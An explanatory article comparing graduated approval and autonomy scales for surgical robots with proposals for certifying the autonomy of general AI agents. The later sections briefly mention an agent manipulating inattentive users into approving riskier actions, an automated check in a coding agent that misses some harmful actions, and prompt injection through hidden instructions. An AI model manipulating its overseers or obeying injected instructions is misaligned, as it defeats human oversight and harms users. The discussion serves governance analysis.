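# Graduated autonomy approval in surgical robotics as a model for AI deployment

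## Surgical robots, AI agents and approval in steps

A surgical robot is a powered, software-controlled machine that moves or guides instruments during an operation. The most common ones reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon sitting at a console. A few cut bone themselves while a surgeon watches, and research groups are testing machines whose software plans each movement itself.

Graduated autonomy approval is the idea that a machine should gain independence in steps, moving to the next step only if evidence from the current one supports it. Surgery has the beginnings of such a system. In the United States, a maker needs the government's permission before selling a robot, hospitals decide which surgeons may use it, and injuries are reported to the regulator. AI developers face a similar problem with general AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a person's behalf with less and less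 human review. Whether the surgical arrangements could govern those agents depends on how they work in practice, and they have more gaps than the phrase "graduated autonomy" suggests.

### Three kinds of surgical robot

The best-known surgical robot is da Vinci, from the Californian company Intuitive. It is teleoperated, meaning its instruments reproduce the movements a surgeon makes at a console. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices in the United States, describes the usual layout in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*: a console with a three-dimensional view of the operating site, a bedside cart with three or four jointed arms, and a separate cart for supporting equipment such as the light source. The FDA adds that the machine is "not actually a robot", because a person has to direct everything it does during an operation.

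Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 and more than 20 million patients in total by the end of that year. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed systems at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Because surgeons controlled the robots in these operations, we can learn a good deal from them about training, breakages and complications, but very little about how a robot performs without a surgeon controlling it.

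TSolution One, from THINK Surgical, instead mills bone along a path that the surgeon set beforehand. The system descends from Robodoc, which in 1992 became the first robot used in orthopaedic surgery. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore used it for total knee arthroplasty (TKA), or knee replacement. The patient first has a CT scan. At a workstation, the surgeon fits a virtual implant to a three-dimensional model of the thighbone and shinbone, which takes 15 to 20 minutes and determines where the cuts will go. In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, connects the leg rigidly to the robot and records the position of landmarks on the bone so that the software can align the plan with the real leg. The surgeon then starts the robot, which makes all the cuts while the surgeon keeps control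 of a manual override button.

The button mattered because the system could not tell types of tissue apart. The surgeon had to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the machine. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes a more recent procedure in which the surgeon can revise the plan during the operation but still supervises the milling to protect soft tissue.

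The robot's cuts are accurate. None of the Singapore group's patients who had robotic surgery ended up with a leg more than 3° out of line, against 19.4% of those who had conventional surgery. Most of the research that Liow and colleagues reviewed, however, found no significant difference in how well the knees worked afterwards. Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021), in *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, had three surgeons each plan and cut ten artificial knees with TSolution One. One had more than 15 years of independent practice in the operation and another did not yet perform it alone. All 30 knees came out within 3 mm and 3° of the plan, and the differences between surgeons were too small to matter clinically. Cosendey and colleagues think those differences probably came from recording points on the bone, which people still did by hand. The robot also made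 consistent errors of its own, typically placing the thighbone cuts 1.6 mm too far in the same direction. A robot can therefore reduce the differences between surgeons and still repeat the same error from patient to patient.

The surgeon's power to take over from the robot is the main safeguard in this design, but taking over partway through an operation can also harm the patient. The Singapore surgeons abandoned the robotic procedure in 10% of their patients and finished by conventional means, and Liow and colleagues cite a rate of 22% from elsewhere. A common problem was that the system registered the knee as outside the cutter's range. Up to 3.2% of patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors that followed an abandoned robotic procedure.

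The third kind of robot is controlled by a learned policy instead of following a path drawn in advance. To make the policy, researchers record people doing a task and fit a program that turns sensor readings into the next movement. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution (2026)* reports a trial of such a policy on four live rabbits, as part of work on removing the appendix through small incisions. The policy issued commands five times a second and could fire an electrosurgical tool, which cuts or seals tissue with electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. In three animals the policy had control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. In the fourth, safety software that enforces the robot's joint limits stopped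 the arm before the policy acted on any tissue.

Half a minute of control in a rabbit is far from an operation on a person, but researchers have been developing such capabilities for a decade. *ArthroCut (2026)* lists the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot as a landmark because it stitched soft tissue in live animals under supervision and later joined sections of bowel in pigs. Still, *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy (2026)* reports that autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research" and counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass by itself. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine (2026)* records that participants in a national workshop expected humans to keep leading complex surgery on soft, shifting tissue for the foreseeable future.

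### Who decides what

In the United States, no single body controls what a surgical robot does to a patient. The FDA authorizes the device for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose and the patients and conditions it covers. The FDA generally does not regulate the practice of medicine, so the doctor, the hospital and the profession largely decide how to use an authorized device.

Cancer surgery shows how far the use of surgical robots can go beyond what the FDA has authorized. The agency has cleared robotic devices for removing the womb, the prostate and part of the colon, which are common operations in people with cancer. Those clearances rest on 30 days of patient follow-up. The FDA has never authorized a robotic system specifically for preventing or treating cancer, and it states that nobody has established the effect on survival or recurrence. Surgeons still use the robots for cancer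 patients, and the FDA has responded with warnings and advice.

Responsibility for training is divided in the same way. The FDA expects manufacturers to provide adequate training programmes, but it does not supervise or accredit doctors' training. Hospitals must ensure that their surgeons hold suitable credentials for the robot, and specialty boards track surgeons' certification.

Courts become involved last, when an injured patient sues. Responsibility is easier to assign in teleoperation, where a surgeon controls every movement, than when the robot has more autonomy. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026), a trauma surgeon, asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for the harm. Jacobs treats the question as open and wants the profession to settle it before an accident forces it to.

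Medical devices also become harder to distinguish from medical practice as robots do more. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, point out that a robot able to make medical decisions is practising medicine as well as being a device. They suggest that the FDA could certify that the design is safe and the medical profession could license the robot surgeon, as it now licenses human surgeons.

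For the device itself, a US maker has three main routes to permission:

- **510(k) clearance** requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The earlier device is the predicate.
- **De Novo** is for a new kind of device, of low or moderate risk, that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is the strictest route. It applies to high-risk devices and normally calls for clinical evidence.

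The FDA's 2019 decision on TSolution One, reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, illustrates these terms. The intended use is planning a first-time knee replacement and preparing the ends of the thighbone and shinbone for it, under the surgeon's direction, and the document lists only one compatible make of implant. The predicate was THINK Surgical's own earlier robot for hips, and the route was a 510(k). That is the usual route for surgical robots, all of which are in the FDA's moderate-risk class according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide for manufacturers. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost about $31 million on average through a 510(k) and $94 million through a PMA.

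### What a general AI agent is

A general AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks in many domains. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are an example. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes assistants that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. OpenAI tests such agents on errands like booking a class, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Each Dot works on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

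The authorization for TSolution One, the knee robot, specifies the joint, the bones and the implant. What a Dot can do, by contrast, depends on the accounts and services its user connects, so two people with the same subscription may have given their Dots very different powers. The underlying software also changes quickly. Dots started out on GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI began sending some of their tasks to other, cheaper models, and later that month it released two more.

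OpenAI did introduce Dots in stages. Subscribers paying $100 a month had them first, and on 2 December the company opened them to those paying $20 and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It said that work with the first group had made Dots more reliable, and that its models now needed less computing power. Some of this reasoning would be familiar to a surgeon, but the stages expanded who could use Dots. Nothing in Forlini's account suggests that Dots had to do well at less risky tasks before they were allowed to spend money, and OpenAI itself judged them ready.

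### The case for widening permission in steps

Applied to agents like these, the surgical idea means that permission should widen only as evidence accumulates and should be reversible.

The argument for approving AI agents in steps is that nobody can show before release that an agent will behave well on every task its users might give it. A regulator or company that must give a final yes or no therefore has to gamble or refuse. With steps, an agent could begin by drafting emails for its user to send. If the drafts prove reliable over many thousands of cases, it could send routine messages alone, and later spend money up to a limit. Early mistakes would do little harm, because the agent would have little power when people knew least about it, and each stage would produce a record for deciding whether to allow the next. If that record worsened, or the developer swapped in a new model with no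 record, the agent's permissions would be reduced again.

Approval in steps depends largely on whether performance under supervision predicts performance without it. The knee robot gives reason for caution, because counting only its completed operations would leave out the one in ten that the Singapore surgeons abandoned and make it look better than it was. An agent's record would be similarly misleading if its user corrected its drafts and nobody logged the corrections. Permission is also hard to withdraw safely. Abandoning a procedure in effect withdrew the robot's permission mid-task, and some patients then needed repeat surgery. A business that had rebuilt its work around an agent might also be harmed if the agent's permission were withdrawn.

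No regulator has adopted an official set of levels for surgical autonomy. Yang and colleagues noted in 2017 that medical robots, unlike road vehicles, had no defined levels of automation, and they offered six levels as "one possible framework". Later writers have adapted the idea without agreeing on the details. For example, the 2017 scheme puts teleoperated robots at Level 0, while MedDeviceGuide puts da Vinci, which is teleoperated, at Level 1.

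The surgical model, as people might call it, is a set of separate mechanisms run by different institutions. The FDA authorizes a device for stated uses and can approve some later changes in advance. Hospitals decide who may operate it and how closely to supervise them. Makers and hospitals report harms after sale, and courts handle injury cases. Nobody designed these mechanisms as successive steps toward autonomy, and a good record under one does not automatically earn a robot more independence under another. In 2019, the FDA extended TSolution One's authorization from hips to knees, supported by a 115-patient trial that THINK Surgical had run, but the robot gained no additional independence from the surgeon. The Innolitics copy of the file compares the two versions line by line and lists the user controls, including the stop button, as "same".

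## Scales of autonomy for robots and agents

Saying that TSolution One gained no independence between its hip and knee versions requires a way to measure independence. Engineers usually use a numbered scale. Sheridan and Verplank devised an early one, with ten levels, for machines that people control remotely under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best known today is the car industry's, which runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. Surgeons and AI researchers have adapted it.

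Graduated approval would depend heavily on such a scale. A regulator that wants to grant independence one level at a time has to know which level a machine has reached. Different experts should assign the same machine to the same level, but they often disagree about surgical robots.

### Six levels for medical robots

At Level 0 of the scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017, the machine does what its user commands. A teleoperated robot is at this level even if its software shrinks the surgeon's hand movements to make them finer, because the result is still the movement the surgeon wanted. At Level 1, the surgeon keeps continuous control, but the robot also shapes the movement. It might resist when an instrument approaches a boundary set in software, called a virtual fixture.

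At Level 2, the robot takes over carrying out the task. For example, in a running suture, which is a row of stitches made with a single thread, the surgeon indicates where the stitches should go, and the robot sews them while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary. Yang and colleagues describe this as a change from continuous to discrete control, because the surgeon gives an instruction instead of steering the robot.

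At Level 3 the machine also generates strategies for doing the task, and a person either picks one or approves the machine's choice. The example is a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. This doesn't fit the definition very well, since nobody approves a strategy before each stride. Later writers have interpreted Level 3 in several ways.

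At Level 4, the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. Yang and colleagues compare it to a resident, a doctor in specialist training who operates under a senior surgeon. At Level 5, the robot needs no human and could perform any procedure that, say, a general surgeon performs. They called this science fiction in 2017, but thought that some devices had already reached Level 3. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, by a different group (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), still uses the scale and reports that no robot has reached Level 5.

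### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

The six levels are ordered as if a machine takes over the movements first, then the planning, then the medical judgement, but real systems need not follow that order. For example, no level describes a program that does some of the planning, by proposing where an implant should go, while the surgeon does all the cutting by hand.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, avoided this problem in its 2017 technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the IEC describes autonomy by who performs each of four functions: generating an "option" (a possible course of action), selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With the running suture, the surgeon generates and selects the option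 by marking the line, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the result.

Even if each function belonged entirely to the human or entirely to the machine, there would be 16 possible combinations. A six-level scale has to merge or leave out most of them. Nagy and Haidegger accept this and present their own six levels as a simplified way to judge, in general, how far surgical robots have developed.

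Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), has the familiar six levels but defines them with the IEC's four verbs:

- **Level 0:** There is no robot, and the surgeon does everything.
- **Level 1:** The surgeon generates, selects, executes and monitors every action, and the robot helps with the execution and monitoring. Teleoperation belongs here.
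- **Level 2:** The robot executes and monitors a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selected. It cannot generate a plan, so the surgeon supplies the necessary information.
- **Level 3:** The robot generates strategies for the individual patient. The surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out.
- **Level 4:** The robot generates the strategies and selects the best one, which the surgeon approves. It must be able to finish the procedure without the surgeon's help, although it may ask for help if it becomes too uncertain.
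- **Level 5:** The robot needs no approval and deals with complications by itself.

LASR's definitions are clearer than those of 2017, but the level numbers no longer all mean the same thing. The most obvious change is that teleoperation moves from Level 0 to Level 1. A less obvious change affects robots that pick a strategy for a surgeon to approve. Yang and colleagues put them at Level 3, but LASR treats the robot's selection of the plan as a mark of Level 4. Two writers can therefore agree about everything a robot does and still give it different levels, and they may not notice why if they write only the number without naming the scale.

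Long procedures are also hard to grade, because the division of work can change from one part to the next. Yang, Kang and colleagues discuss removing a blood clot from an artery in the brain, which involves getting into a blood vessel, steering a wire and catheter to the brain, and taking out the clot. They recommend automating the steering first, because it is the hardest part. Local staff with modest training can do the first part well, and either a machine or the staff could do the last under a remote expert's guidance. One could grade the steering, but a single grade for the whole procedure would be misleading. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons work with robots, recommends describing autonomy separately for each function and stating the conditions in which the function works, how it hands over to a person and who is accountable for it.

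### How many robots are at each level

Lee and colleagues used LASR to classify the robots that surgeons can buy. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases, covering decisions from 2015 to 2023, and read 6,445 documents in full. After grouping versions of the same machine, they had 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. None were at Level 4 or 5.

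The robots above Level 1 do very different jobs. Four are at Level 2. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the surgeon has completed a treatment map. CorPath GRX has a set of automatic movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels. THINK Surgical's TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand. Senhance, a system for abdominal surgery, controls its camera automatically. The three robots at Level 3 are TSolution One, ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants, and a prostate biopsy robot that proposes where to put the needle.

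No newer count seems to have replaced this one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on it and calls it the most rigorous mapping available. The total is certainly out of date, though. For example, BioWorld reported in December 2025 that the FDA had cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus. Surgeons operate both systems from a console, so both would add to the Level 1 count.

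These percentages count types of robot, not operations. Da Vinci alone accounts for millions of operations a year, so the share of robotic operations at Level 1 is probably well above 86%. LASR also grades a robot by its most autonomous function, even if that function is a small part of the operation. LASR puts teleoperated robots at Level 1, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that most robots guide the surgeon's hand. Many of the robots at Level 1 would be at Level 0 on the 2017 scale.

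The absence of robots above Level 3 also depends partly on definitions. Lee and colleagues excluded robots that deliver radiation because these require no incision. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give one such robot as an example of high autonomy. It performs stereotactic radiosurgery, delivering a planned dose to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. They also put laser eye surgery at Level 4, since the laser cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. They describe the heart pacemaker as "level 5 in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

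### Grading a robot that mills bone

The schemes differ widely on TSolution One, which mills bone to a plan while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues call robotic bone milling "a level-4 action on tissue". In *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) use the 2017 scale for a table of milestones and give the same line of machines three grades: Level 0 for Robodoc preparing a thighbone in 1992, Level 2 for Robodoc replacing a knee with computer planning in 2000, and Level 3 for TSolution One. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns Level 2 to similar dental robots, which drill the jawbone according to a plan. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* describes Robodoc as "fully autonomous", but notes that the surgeon must press the emergency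 stop if something unexpected happens.

The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, adopted a definition that requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". The agency concluded that no robot on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously, so it preferred the term "robotically-assisted". Lee and colleagues take the term to mean that none of the robots the FDA has cleared has any autonomy.

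The FDA's definition covers devices that work through small incisions, so it doesn't apply to TSolution One, which cuts bone by itself after a surgeon opens the knee. The FDA has a separate product code for computer-controlled orthopaedic systems. Innolitics publishes a copy of it, which refers to the "execution of surgical movements" by robotic instruments "under user supervision". That fairly describes what TSolution One does. The agency's more specific category therefore allows for some autonomy, although its general term implies none.

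Asking the IEC's four questions resolves most of the disagreement. Everyone agrees that the surgeon selects the plan and the robot executes it. Both monitor the milling. The robot checks that the bone is where it should be, and the surgeon protects the soft tissue, which the robot cannot recognize. The only real dispute is about who generates the plan. Lee and colleagues write that the robot does, but Liow and colleagues, who used the system on patients, describe planning software that lets the surgeon create the plan and examine the expected result. If Liow and colleagues are right, TSolution One fits LASR's own definition of Level 2 better than Level 3, because the surgeon supplies the information and the robot carries out the task.

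Gumbs and colleagues reach a higher grade because they consider whether the machine or the surgeon's hand performs the step that changes the tissue. They acknowledge that the autonomy in their examples is programmed, not learned. Grading this way supports their main argument, that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous. It is less convincing as a reading of the 2017 scale, because a robot at Level 4 makes medical decisions, which a bone mill does not do.

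These differences would matter a great deal if a regulator attached duties to a level, for example by requiring stronger evidence for robots at Level 4 and above. The maker of a bone mill could argue that its robot was at Level 2, and a critic could use the same published literature to argue that it was at Level 4. A rule based on the four functions would leave less to argue about, although the maker and the critic might still disagree about how much of the planning the software had done.

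### Why a level does not measure risk

Lee and colleagues want regulators to take account of autonomy levels, but they warn that levels do not fully classify risk, because "risk is ultimately procedure-specific". In their own list, ARTAS iX, which harvests hair, is at Level 3, while AquaBeam, which cuts away part of the prostate, is at Level 2. Few patients would worry more about the hair harvesting. The levels differ because of how much of the planning the software does, but the danger depends mostly on what the machine cuts and what lies next to it.

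The pacemaker is a stronger example of this. If Gumbs and colleagues are right to put it at Level 5, one of the most familiar medical devices is also one of the most autonomous. Yang and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2017, when they observed that a Level 3 robot helping someone at home and a Level 3 surgical robot could need quite different rules. They also observed that medical robots, unlike cars, have an almost unlimited range of tasks, settings and risks.

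Nagy and Haidegger combine the level of autonomy with two other scales, each running from 1 to 5. The first measures the complexity of the environment. Simple training models are at the bottom, bone is in the middle because it is rigid, and living tissue that moves and changes shape is at the top. The second measures the complexity of the task. Clearing debris is at 3 because it takes little understanding of the scene. Suturing is at 4. Stopping a sudden bleed is at 5 because it requires anatomical knowledge and the ability to predict what will happen.

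On these scales, bone milling looks much less demanding than stitching a live bowel, even where the two have the same level of autonomy. That helps explain why surgeons have used bone mills on patients since the 1990s, while robots that stitch soft tissue by themselves are still in the laboratory. But Nagy and Haidegger designed their scales to compare research systems, and even an easy cut can kill a patient if it is next to a major artery. None of the three scales measures how badly a mistake by the robot would hurt the patient, or whether anybody could repair the damage.

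### Scales for AI agents

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several autonomy scales that researchers have proposed for AI agents. The scales differ on basic matters, including whose role they describe. One uses "consultant" for an AI system that contributes when a person calls on it, while another uses it for the person when the AI does most of the work.

The second of these, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), is the closest equivalent to the surgical scales. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, the developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

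Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's agency depends a lot on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent that can browse the web and run code but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

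An imaginary agent receives the same request at all five levels, with its model and tools fixed, to show that autonomy can vary independently of them. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code. |
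| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to pursue. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires approval. |
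| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log or shut it down, and nothing else. |

Unlike the surgical scales, which mostly describe what the machine does, this one describes what is left for the person to do. This is useful in practice because each level comes with controls that a developer has to build. For example, the user needs a way to take over at Level 2 and at least an emergency off switch at Level 5.

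The bone mill can be graded on this scale too, but its grade changes between planning and milling. The surgeon is an operator, or perhaps a collaborator, while planning the implant, and is close to an observer with an off switch during the milling.

Many developers would like their agents to operate at Level 4, but Feng and colleagues worry that users may stop paying attention and approve whatever appears on the screen. They also worry that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this inattention and gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. In either case, the agent would officially be at Level 4 but behave much as it would at Level 5. An agent can also misjudge which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and then the user never sees a request.

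### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels to approve agents. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This would be modeled on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in stated conditions. In an autonomy case, the developer would argue only that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organization or a company, would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate would be included in the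 agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could read it.

A certificate could also lapse if the developer gave the agent a tool for changing a database, or moved it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, because the old evidence might no longer describe its behaviour. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

The testing method is less developed than the paperwork. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which sets an agent's level by how much help it needs from a person or another AI system. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it doesn't, the helper starts giving approvals, as a Level 4 user would, and gives more help in each later round until the agent succeeds.

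This test would identify an agent that cannot proceed without permission, because the agent would stall in the first round. But it would misrate an agent that never asks for help and makes mistakes. That agent would fail alone and succeed with a lot of help, so it would be rated as having low autonomy even though its developer built it to act alone. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, whereas the certificate is meant to limit how much the agent does without help. Careless agents that act alone are the ones the certificate should identify for safety.

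Even with a better test, a certificate would leave out most of what determines risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that can earn money entirely by itself (Level 5) and one that can do so once its user clicks "approve" (Level 4). The risks are similar. They use the example to criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for treating autonomous success at a task as a threshold, and it applies equally to reading a Level 4 certificate as evidence of safety. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance controls at the higher ones. A regulator who looked only at the level would impose different controls on the two agents despite their similar risks.

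### Scales with more than one dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile each agent by grading four properties. One is autonomy, which they grade on a six-level scale adapted from the car industry's. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity (how well it can break a difficult aim into parts and balance them), and generality (the range of areas in which it works).

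Efficacy is the dimension most obviously missing from the surgical scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. They distinguish simulated environments, "mediated" ones where the agent acts through people, and physical ones. Limited control of a simulation gets a grade of 1 out of 5, while equally limited control of physical objects gets a 3 because nobody can reset the physical world.

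A rule based on autonomy alone would treat two of their examples identically, even though they differ in efficacy and generality. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has an autonomy grade of 3, and so does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, when it has tools such as control of a web browser. But AlphaGo has a 1 for efficacy, since it can only affect a game, and a 1 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a 3 for each.

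Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't discuss the bone mill, but by their definitions it would probably have an autonomy grade of 1, since it performs one automated task and the surgeon directly oversees everything else. Its efficacy would be at least 3, because it acts on a physical object and the bone doesn't grow back into its old shape. "Low autonomy with substantial physical effects" describes the machine much better than "Level 3" or "Level 4".

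*Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single label can hide important differences, so it recommends reporting four things about any clinical robot: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what its AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets the goals and remains accountable.

Profiles also have drawbacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy grades as heuristics that need refining for particular uses, and people could argue about four grades just as they argue about one. A regulator would also have to decide how to combine the grades, and it isn't obvious whether an agent with high autonomy and low efficacy should face stricter rules than one with low autonomy and high efficacy. The grades can also change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools.

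### Grading an agent that changes during a session

A surgical robot does roughly the same thing every time, but a general agent doesn't, and its level of autonomy can change within a single task. When arranging a trip, for example, an agent like one of OpenAI's Dots might read the user's calendar without asking, ask whether the user would prefer an early flight, wait for approval before paying, and then watch for delays in the background. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user would be roughly an observer, then a consultant, then an approver, then an observer again.

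Users also change the level deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to Resilient Cyber, a computer security newsletter, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. The agent's level therefore depended partly on how experienced its user was. Digital Watch reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, usually when something looked unusual. A scale based on approvals would record that these users had stopped checking each step in advance, but not that they interrupted more often.

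A developer can raise or lower the autonomy level for all users at once by changing the default. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a change for most of the company's subscription plans. An automated check now reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

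This moves the agent from Level 4 towards Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is less involved. However, Anthropic reports that in its tests the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If that holds in ordinary use, the agent became more autonomous while one kind of risk fell. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, since they tire of it and stop reading. But in 11% of the cases he discusses, the check would not have prevented the harmful action. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Autonomy levels don't record whether an agent is exposed to such material, which depends on what it is reading at the time.

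A single autonomy level can still be useful as a ceiling. A certificate that capped an agent at Level 4 would rule out operation at Level 5 without having to describe every moment of the agent's work. The cap would be meaningful if the agent's software enforced it, but it would give little information about any particular action, because the same cap would cover an agent that drafts letters and one that moves money.

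It makes more sense to set an agent's degree of independence separately for each action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach and separates an agent's autonomy from its permission to take part in an action. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are observing, proposing an action, acting after approval, acting alone within set limits, and delegating to other agents. The travel agent could then be allowed to search for flights by itself, pay only after approval, and only suggest changes to the user's insurance. This is closer to the IEC's four questions than to a ladder, since it sets who may do what for each action.

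Such a list of permissions is harder to certify than a single level because it keeps changing. Under the rules Feng and colleagues propose, a new tool can invalidate an agent's certificate. TSolution One's maker might add a tool every few years, but the user of a general agent can connect a new email account or payment card in under a minute. A certifier who applied the rule strictly would have to re-examine the agent each time.

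## Permission to sell a surgical robot

The FDA usually compares a new or altered surgical robot with one already on sale, so it rarely has to examine a robot from the beginning. Most makers have therefore never had to prove, without reference to another device, that their robot is safe and effective.

### Comparison with an earlier device

A maker seeking 510(k) clearance starts by choosing a predicate, and it can ask the FDA for advice before it applies. Written feedback usually takes 70 days, according to *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by a deputy director of the FDA office that handles surgical devices.

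The application compares the new robot with the older one, and both must have the same intended use. If they also use the same technology, the maker has little left to prove. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and that the new robot performs as well as the old one. Much of the evidence comes from engineering tests. A maker might measure how closely an instrument follows the surgeon's hand or have surgeons try the robot on cadavers.

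Clearance lets the maker sell the robot for the uses listed in its indications for use. Robot makers and the FDA have argued for years about how specific that list should be. At a 2015 FDA meeting, companies and doctors wanted the agency to treat robots like any other surgical tool, according to *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (The Gray Sheet, 2015). A scalpel's maker does not need separate permission for each operation. The FDA did not take this approach. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) complain that the agency now clears new robots for specific uses and treats them "almost as if they were therapeutics".

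This list of procedures is the closest thing to graduated permission in surgery. A maker can start with a few operations and later submit evidence for more. But each addition expands what the surgeon may do with the robot under its label, and the robot need not become more autonomous.

### Robots without a predicate, and high-risk devices

A maker whose robot has no suitable predicate can request De Novo authorization if the robot's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then assesses the risks directly. If it grants the request, it creates a regulation for that type of device, including special controls that every later device of the type must also meet. The first robot can then serve as a predicate, so competitors can use the 510(k) route.

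The De Novo decision for Virtual Incision's robot, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), shows what such controls look like. The maker has to test whether people can use the system safely where they will actually use it. The label has to summarize the clinical testing in detail, including the harms, and list the procedures for which the FDA considers the robot safe. It must also warn that nobody has evaluated the robot's effect on cancer outcomes such as survival and recurrence. The FDA can remove or change that warning if the maker submits clinical data that justify doing so.

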